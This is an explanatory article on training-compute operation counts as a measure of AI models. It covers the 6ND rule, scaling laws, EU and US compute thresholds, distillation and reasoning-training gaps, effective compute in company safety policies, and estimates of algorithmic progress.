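# Alternatives to counting floating-point operations as a measure of AI computation

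## What an operation count measures, and the two jobs it is given

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model, is the usual measure of a model's scale. Forecasters extrapolate it to predict what future systems will be able to do, and lawmakers use it to decide which developers must take extra precautions. The European Union's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler discuss in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Alternatives include adjusting the count for better algorithms, scoring how well a model predicts text, counting the operations used to run a model, using a measure from physics or the theory of computation, and testing what the model can do.

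### Operations and speed

Our World in Data defines a floating-point operation (FLOP) simply as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. "Floating-point" describes how computers store decimal numbers, as a string of digits plus an exponent that places the point. A FLOP count is a total, like litres of fuel burnt. The speed of a chip or data centre is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People often write "FLOPS" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

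Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Some older papers count in petaflop-days instead. A petaflop-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Six operations per parameter per token

People use a rule of thumb to estimate the total number of operations in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of training text, rather than counting each operation.

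A transformer, the standard design for a language model, consists mostly of large matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This computation, called the forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token.

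Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the true next token more probable. It costs about twice as much, for a reason that *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) sets out. For each layer of the model, the computer has to find two gradients: how the error depends on the layer's inputs (which the layers before it need) and how it depends on the layer's own parameters (which the update needs). Each gradient takes about as much multiplying as the forward pass did, so the backward pass costs 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for a training run on D tokens:

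C ≈ 6 × N × D

For example, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This gives C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports and almost four times the European threshold.

The same total can be calculated from the hardware. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, notes that C also equals the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the running time. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each, roughly 41% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 days without interruption. An outsider who knows the number of chips, their actual speed and the length of the run can therefore estimate the count without seeing the model.

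The rule leaves out the work a transformer does in comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this work. For Llama 3.1 405B, it comes to about 4% of the forward pass at the 8,192-token length Meta used for most of pretraining, but about two thirds at the 131,072-token length of a later phase.

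Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) sets N to the number of parameters that are active for a given token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so its count for 17 trillion tokens is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times too high.

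### Pretraining, post-training and inference

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no one has to label the data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better one can guess what comes next, the fewer bits one needs to store the text. The usual score is the pretraining loss, where lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token of text it has not seen. Llama's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is for this stage.

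Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, and it turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 was fairly simple. Over several rounds, the model imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of answers which one people preferred. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that such fine-tuning took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, with 14% the highest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, and they advised regulators to leave it out of the count. Developers have since moved much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to favor the kinds of attempts that score well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* traces OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to this shift. The gains can be large. *The Case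 Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The rule of six also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to generate its attempts, at 2N FLOP per token, before it can learn from them.

Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only forward passes, so Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. A thousand-token answer takes about as much computation as one chip does in two seconds of training. Inference takes 2N FLOP per token and pretraining takes 6N, so total inference compute overtakes pretraining compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For this model, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Training compute excludes all inference, including the long chains of reasoning that newer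 models work through before they answer.

### Why the count became a common currency

Engineers would have counted operations anyway, to budget for chips. What made the count interesting to everyone else was a discovery about pretraining loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

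L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. A relation of this form is a power law. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the exponent sets its slope. With an exponent of 0.050, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050, or 0.966, which reduces it by a little over 3%. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

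Those are steep diminishing returns, but the law was attractive because it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A developer could train a few small models, draw the line and estimate what a far more expensive run would achieve. The law applied only with enough data, a suitable batch size and the best model size for the compute budget.

It also could not hold forever, as its discoverers acknowledged, because a pure power law sends the loss towards zero and no predictor can guess every next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form with a floor, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

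L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. A, B, α and β come from the fit. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, the values of N and D that minimize the loss are proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and C^(α/(α+β)) respectively. With these values, the second and third terms both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The loss above E is therefore again a power law in compute, provided that the developer splits the budget well.

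### Equal counts, unequal models

That proviso mattered in practice. The 2020 analysis implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. This was the thinking behind very large models such as GPT-3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the disagreement partly to the small size of most of the earlier team's models and partly to its use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

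To test their advice, they then trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists their training computation as 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, the scores were 54.4% and 65.1%.

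The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the Chinchilla rule alone reaches the same loss as the older one with between 1.75 and 4 times less compute, with the larger saving at the larger scale. According to the extrapolation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the new split and the earlier switch to transformers could together account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023.

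Developers also depart from the best split on purpose. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, this took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla, for a model with about a ninth of the parameters. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute, but a smaller model takes fewer FLOP to run, so the extra FLOP in training save FLOP at inference. Two developers with the same operation count may therefore have had different aims.

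### A threshold and a forecast

Whether such flaws are serious depends on whether the number is used for forecasting or regulation, since a measure can suit one purpose and fail the other. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, draws this distinction for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but finds drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

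A legal threshold should meet three tests, which Heim and Koessler include in a longer list of useful features:

- **Early measurement.** The number should be available before release and preferably before training, since some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, have to start while the run is under way.
- **Outside verification.** Someone other than the developer, for instance the company that rents out the chips, should be able to check the number without seeing trade secrets.
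- **Resistance to gaming.** A developer should not be able to lower the number without also making the model less capable. A single benchmark score fails here, because a developer can hold it down while leaving the model's real abilities almost intact.

The operation count must also be related to risk, but the relationship can be loose if exceeding the threshold only triggers further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler defend training compute for this limited use. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, suitable as a first filter but not for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

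An input to a forecast must meet two conditions. The first is that it must itself be predictable, because there is no point in explaining capability by a quantity that is just as hard to foresee. Computing power is reasonably predictable, since chip factories and data centres take years to plan. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of trend estimates from a research group, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023.

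The second test is a stable link to capability. The link can be very good within one developer's training recipe. Before the main run, Meta trained small Llama models with at most 10^22 FLOP and related their compute to the probability they gave to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, also using older Llama 2 models. Meta combined the two relationships to extrapolate across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute, and slightly underestimated the final score of the 405-billion-parameter model.

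Across companies and years, the link is looser. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation based on computing power, adds a correction for improving algorithms, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. A leading model also need not come from one of the largest training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, used less than 10^26 FLOP, even counting post-training, according to company statements relayed by the pseudonymous commenter backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Epoch AI had extrapolated from past trends that around 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027.

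## The case for counting raw training operations

Heim and Koessler, who have written one of the fullest defences of the operation count, recommend it only as a first filter. Measures more closely tied to actual harm, such as a risk estimate or a thorough test of a model's abilities, are slow and expensive, and experts disagree about how to carry them out. Cheaper measures such as the operation count are less closely tied to harm, so Heim and Koessler want them to trigger only duties that are fairly light or easy to lift later, such as notifying the government and testing the model. They want the test results to determine which safeguards the model needs.

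Regulators in other fields also use numerical thresholds to decide what needs closer attention. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though platforms don't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

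Heim and Koessler concede that compute tracks risk loosely, which is a serious problem for a measure of risk but less serious for the filter they propose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others ability seems to jump suddenly as loss gradually falls. How much harm an ability leads to also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

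### Why the count is practical

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to work out the number of operations in advance, whereas a test score is not available until there is a model to test.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how an outsider could check the count. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and they could convert those hours into a count of operations. Because a few companies dominate the cloud market, a regulator would have few to deal with.

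With a given training method, a developer who cuts the number of operations to evade a threshold gets a weaker model. Over time, better methods make it possible to train equally capable models with fewer operations, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress rather than evasion. According to the law article, however, companies may find creative ways to account for their compute, and they could rent chips in countries with looser rules. One remedy it mentions is monitoring some computing below the threshold to catch developers who split up or outsource their training.

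According to the article, the count is also useful where no threshold exists. In a negligence case, a court may have to decide whether a developer should have foreseen some harm. A very large training run would be evidence that the developer expected a powerful model.

### Sparing small firms

A limit on operations is also roughly a limit on spending, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. They count only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call rather optimistic, so the full cost of developing a model is higher.

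Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* mainly argues that thresholds spare low-risk models from expensive tests. Suppose a regulator worries that a future model will help an amateur build a biological weapon. Without some threshold, the regulator would have to demand tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such risk. Many start-ups could not afford this, though large companies could.

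The argument works best for a threshold near the top of the range. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, they knew of one model officially reported by its developer to have passed 10^25 FLOP, and of perhaps a handful of others. By contrast, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23. But a fixed threshold catches more companies each year, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Seven million dollars is also not much for a well-funded start-up.

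One remedy is to write a cost threshold into the law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost that much, and more as chips got cheaper. Transformer's comparison also slightly favors the operation count, since a law that applied only to companies with large revenues would exempt start-ups too.

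### How the European Union counts

The EU's AI Act is the most developed example of a compute threshold in law. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the rules. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

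The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the provider must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

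A provider has to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also classify a risky model that the threshold misses, using criteria such as its capabilities and its number of users.

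Providers can estimate the total with the rule of six or from the hardware used. They must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler think such details matter little while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs grow 30% in a little over two months.

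Deciding which operations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that fine-tuning took little compute in 2024, that the published scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that a popular model may be fine-tuned many times, often by other companies, so a new count each time would be a heavy burden. The European Commission instead tells providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

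| Use of computation | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
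| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The provider must count the operations for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ten.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to improve the model and still stay below the threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission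 admits that few modifications currently reach these levels.

### The American thresholds

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to tell the government about models above that level, until President Trump revoked it. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Heim and Koessler doubt that this approach suits specialised biology tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. The quality of the data also matters more to what the tools can do.

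According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. Unlike the European test, that figure did not depend on the size of the original model. California later enacted SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes subsequent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

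### Are all operations worth the same?

All these laws add up operations as if each contributed equally to the finished model. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this assumption is breaking down. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so how they counted the rest mattered little. It matters more now that developers put so much effort into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length.

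The article's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that, according to the article, OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The article estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have done very little, since under the 2020 scaling law, 10% more compute lowers the loss by about half a percent.

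The comparison has two weaknesses. The link between the models and the amount of extra compute are both best guesses. o1 also spends longer thinking before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference rather than training. In a second case, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. That share is larger than in OpenAI's case, but still small for such a large gain.

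Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 10% of that for effective training in reasoning. The total, 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the European threshold. The model could still be far better at mathematics than one that passed the threshold on pretraining alone.

### Computation outside the total

Other operations never enter the total. The most important case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In ordinary pretraining, a model sees only which token came next. In distillation, the student also sees the probability the teacher assigned to every other token, so it learns more from each example. Epoch AI and its coauthors cite DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models,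 with the much larger Behemoth as the teacher.

The training total for a student model depends heavily on which operations are counted. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, using 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the student itself. The teacher also has to process each of those tokens to produce its probabilities, but this takes only a forward pass, or 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

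| What the total includes | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6.0 × 10^23 | No |
| The above and the teacher's forward passes | 4.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The above and the teacher's own training | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The largest total for the same student is almost seventy times the smallest. The European guidelines exclude the teacher's training. They do not mention the teacher's forward passes in distillation, but the general rule and the treatment of private synthetic data suggest that a provider should count them. The student's total would then be 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Using 11 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion would put it over the threshold, almost entirely because of the teacher's forward passes.

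Synthetic text can use up the allowance much faster. If this teacher writes the training text and the company keeps one sample in ten, each kept token takes 8 × 10^12 FLOP to produce and only 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP to train on. About 1.2 trillion such tokens would take the student past 10^25 FLOP. In practice, generating the data usually takes a smaller share of the compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, and the Epoch article calls even that a relatively extreme case. The executive order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

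A smaller but possibly growing gap is that European providers do not have to count the compute used to train reward models. These models score another model's attempts, so their quality limits what it can learn through reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited a strong "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can involve generating and scoring millions of answers.

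There are reasons to leave a teacher model's training compute out of the count for a student model that learns from it. A teacher may have many students, and adding its whole training run to each would count the same operations many times. It would also make a tiny model that runs on a phone look like a frontier system. A company that trains a student on a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used.

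### Does a filter need to be accurate?

The usual reply to the accounting objection is that a filter only has to find the models worth examining. Epoch AI and its co-writers, who make the objection, accept much of this. They expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. They also accept that the count is practical and that it allows comparisons between companies. But they worry that the total could eventually stop identifying even the leading models, as more of what makes a model capable comes from things the total leaves out.

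The strength of this reply depends on who owns the teacher. If the company in the example owns both models, its teacher is above the threshold, and the student is probably the weaker of the two. The European Commission also treats whatever a provider develops from a large pretraining run as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. So the company probably has the same duties for the student as for the teacher, regardless of how many operations the student's own training used.

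If a different company trains the student on the teacher's answers, the filter fails, because the student is a separate model well below 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has no obligation to look for systemic risks. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was, and the filter was meant to identify such models. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

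Reasoning training is a problem for operation counts even when only one company is involved. Transformer suggests adding reinforcement learning or inference to the count, or covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold. The last option would cover more of the right models, but developers would have to test their models to find out whether the law applied, and avoiding such tests was a large part of the case for counting operations.

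Heim and Koessler propose adding a safety margin to the threshold. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. This keeps the count simple, but a regulator worried about models at 10^26 FLOP would have to start at 10^25, where a training run costs millions of dollars rather than tens of millions, so the rule would cover more small firms. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its leading 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the American thresholds, at least, have too little margin.

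## Effective compute: adjusting the count for better algorithms

A raw count of operations doesn't reflect that developers in 2026 can train a much better model than developers in 2018 could with the same number of operations. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by multiplying the training compute by a factor for the quality of the method. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, but still uses the original number, the effective compute doubles.

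### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines it for an old training method A, a new method A′ and a fixed measure of performance, such as pretraining loss. The gain is the function f(C) that makes this statement true for any amount of compute C:

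A′ with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C

"Method" here includes the network design, the optimiser, the split between parameters and tokens, and, in most studies, the training data.

Effective compute comes from reading the statement in the other direction. If a developer has used C′ operations with the new method, the effective compute is the number C that the old method would have needed to do as well:

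C = C′ × f(C)

Suppose a company trained its last model with 10^25 FLOP and uses that model's training method as its reference. Its researchers then find improvements that make training three times as efficient, and apply them in a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model's effective compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times that of the last model, though the raw count has doubled. If the next run is the same size but the methods are twice as efficient again, effective compute reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

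The gain in effective compute depends on how performance is measured. Training on carefully chosen educational text may raise a model's exam scores a lot but do little to reduce its loss on ordinary web pages, so the gain can be much larger when measured by exam scores. The definition also fails if the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, because no amount of compute would then be enough and the effective compute would be infinite.

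Distillation causes a different problem, which Epoch AI points out in a 2026 review. A student model can nearly match its teacher with far fewer operations, but this apparently large gain does not carry over to larger runs. A developer whose best teacher took 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to train a much better model with another 10^25 FLOP.

### Why developers adjust the count

The best argument for effective compute is that the raw count ranks some models wrongly. For example, Chinchilla and Gopher took almost the same number of operations to train, but effective compute ranks Chinchilla higher. Effective compute can also explain how a company might build a model more capable than any before it with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic did in 2026.

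Developers can estimate the gain before they pay for a large run. They train a few small models with each method, plot loss against compute, and measure how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. The MIT researchers did this for several common techniques, changing one component at a time. Their final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip that was already several years old.

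*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "compute multipliers". In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

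The adjusted figure is still in FLOP, so a forecaster can use it in an existing scaling law. A company can also track it during pretraining, so it could be used to decide when to stop and run safety tests.

An outsider has a harder time. The hardware may reveal the raw count, but the multiplier depends on methods that companies keep secret.

### The triggers in company policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote effective compute into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen by 4× or more, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in time because it had no way to convert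 them into compute.

The policy also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model in training had at least as much effective compute as a model that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause the run until that security was in place.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a tighter trigger. It called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled.

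Anthropic's rule drew criticism in June 2024, after the company reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the 4× trigger even though it solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Critics thought the trigger might be too loose if such a large improvement did not reach it. They also complained that Anthropic had not published details of how it calculated effective compute.

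This was a serious omission, because there are at least two reasonable ways to do the calculation. Suppose a company trains three models with the same architecture:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the best split | N | 20N | 120N² |
| Second, smaller and cheaper to run | N/3 | 180N | 360N² |
| Third, with the best split | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² |

The second model performs about as well as the first, since the extra training only makes up for its smaller size. Suppose the company gave the second model a full assessment because six months had passed, and must now decide whether the third needs one. If the company multiplies the raw count by a fixed factor for the model's architecture, effective compute has risen threefold since the second model, which is below the 4× trigger. If it estimates effective compute from performance, the rise is ninefold,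 so the third model needs a full assessment.

Anthropic's 2025 wording supports the second reading. It describes a K-fold increase in effective compute as a performance improvement equivalent to training the baseline model with K times as much compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

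Anthropic dropped the trigger when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer has the section on capability assessment that contained the 4× rule, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include the rule either. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly" more capable model, a threshold it does not define numerically.

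The idea of effective compute still appears in a footnote about AI systems speeding up AI research. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", and doubling the rate of progress would mean a scaleup of roughly 81-fold in a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) says that OpenAI measures the most worrying capabilities during each deployment the framework covers. It also says that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so the company releases better models more often. This is a problem for any testing schedule based on training compute, unless the multiplier includes post-training, the part companies find hardest to measure.

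### Estimates of the rate of progress

A company can measure the gain from its own methods, but anyone else who wants to adjust a count has to assume a general rate of improvement. Published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

In an early estimate reported by the MIT study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. By 2019, that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7× a year.

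The usual reference for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It fits a statistical model that relates a language model's loss to its size, training data and date. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under 3× a year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

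One reason for the uncertainty is that the statistical model treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. The Epoch AI review, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false. It cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argues that the resulting bias could be large in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance with a capability index instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

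capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

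This estimate is fragile because k comes from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Across the families, the uncertainty ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of these estimates. MIRI works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability level falls once another developer has reached it. For each level, it fits a line to the models that set a new record for the least training compute. The median line falls by 16× a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgment of which levels are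 most informative gives about 60×.

Lines like these can be very sensitive to a few models. In an extreme example from the Epoch AI review, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair implies an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year. MIRI also discounts its own 60× figure. It forecasts about 20× for catching up over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

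After reviewing all the language-model studies above, Epoch AI's author gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The author says the guess might change from day to day, and gives a reason to doubt a rate that high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would mean that methods had become about a million times more efficient, and the two networks do not look different enough to account for that.

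The review's first explanation is better data. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages, but they now spend billions of dollars on curated, expert-written and synthetic data for the tasks they care about. If better data accounts for most of the gain, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

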